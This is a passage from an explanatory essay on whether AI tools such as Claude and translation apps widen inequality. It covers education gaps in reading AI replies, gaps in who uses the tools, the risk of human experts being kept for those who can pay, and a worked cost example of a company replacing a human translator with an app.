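People with less schooling may also find Claude's replies harder to read. Anthropic estimated that understanding a reply took, on average, about one more year of education than understanding the request. Some of that difference arises because people type in shorthand and Claude answers in polished prose.

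The best reply to this view is that gaps in the use of a new technology can close quickly. Two years before Pew's 2026 survey, American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. That gap has now closed, though men are still more likely to use them daily. In January, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude use per person would be equal across US states in two to five years if recent trends continued. However, neither example concerns income, and equal use would not guarantee equal results.

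How much skill matters also depends on the task. Anthropic found that translation was among the requests that left Claude the least to decide, because the original text largely determines the answer. Someone who pastes in a letter needs little skill to get a translation, so education should matter less there than in business advice, where a shop owner has to describe the business and choose among suggestions. The case that AI favours educated people is therefore strongest for open-ended advice.

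### Human experts for those who can pay

A third possibility is that services will split, with human experts for people who can afford them and AI for everyone else. Health plans have a financial incentive to do this, since giving patients an app could save nearly all of what they pay telephone interpreters. Private patients could still insist on a human interpreter. Poorer people would nominally still have the service but lose the human who could notice a mistake and be held responsible for it.

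So far, richer people use AI more than poorer people do, and they can use it alongside their lawyers and doctors. A driverless Waymo ride in San Francisco costs more on average than an Uber. Supporters of AI services argue that many people have no access to a human expert. An app might be an improvement, for example, for a patient whose clinic has no interpreter at night.

An app can help a patient who has no interpreter, but when an institution replaces its interpreter with an app, patients are worse off unless the app is nearly as good. Rules such as those for US clinics prevent some of this replacement. However, they cannot supply interpreters where there are none, and a clinic that applies them too strictly may leave its patients with no help at all.

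### One translation app, three users

Suppose a tourist, a migrant at an American clinic and a company all use the same free translation app.

| User | Who gains | Who bears the risk | Who loses income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist reading a menu | The tourist | The tourist | Almost nobody |
| Migrant seeing a doctor | The clinic if it could have called an interpreter, and perhaps the patient if it could not | The patient | The interpreter, if the clinic would have called one |
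| Company translating its product pages | The company | The company and its customers | The translator |

A tourist who would never have hired a translator gains from an AI translation of a menu, and the worst likely result of an error is an unwanted dish. An error could be much more dangerous for a tourist with a nut allergy.

Clinics normally have to provide language help free, so when a clinic uses a translation app instead, only the clinic saves money. The patient bears most of the harm if the app mistranslates a dose. The same person gains much more from using the app at home to read a letter from a child's school, if they would otherwise have to guess what it says.

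In this invented example, the company used to pay a translator $10,000 a year for 200 product pages at $50 each. With the app, it spends $5 of staff time checking each page and loses $100 on each of the 5% of pages that contain errors. Its yearly cost falls to $2,000, a saving of $8,000. A customer who ruins an appliance because a page gave the wrong voltage may bear part of the loss.

The translator loses $10,000 of income but gets the working hours back. If the translator can fill them only with post-editing at half the rate, the net loss is $5,000. The company gains $8,000, so the two together are $3,000 better off, but the company does not have to compensate the translator. If the company cuts its prices, some of the $8,000 goes to its customers, and the effect on inequality depends on whether they are richer or poorer than the translator.
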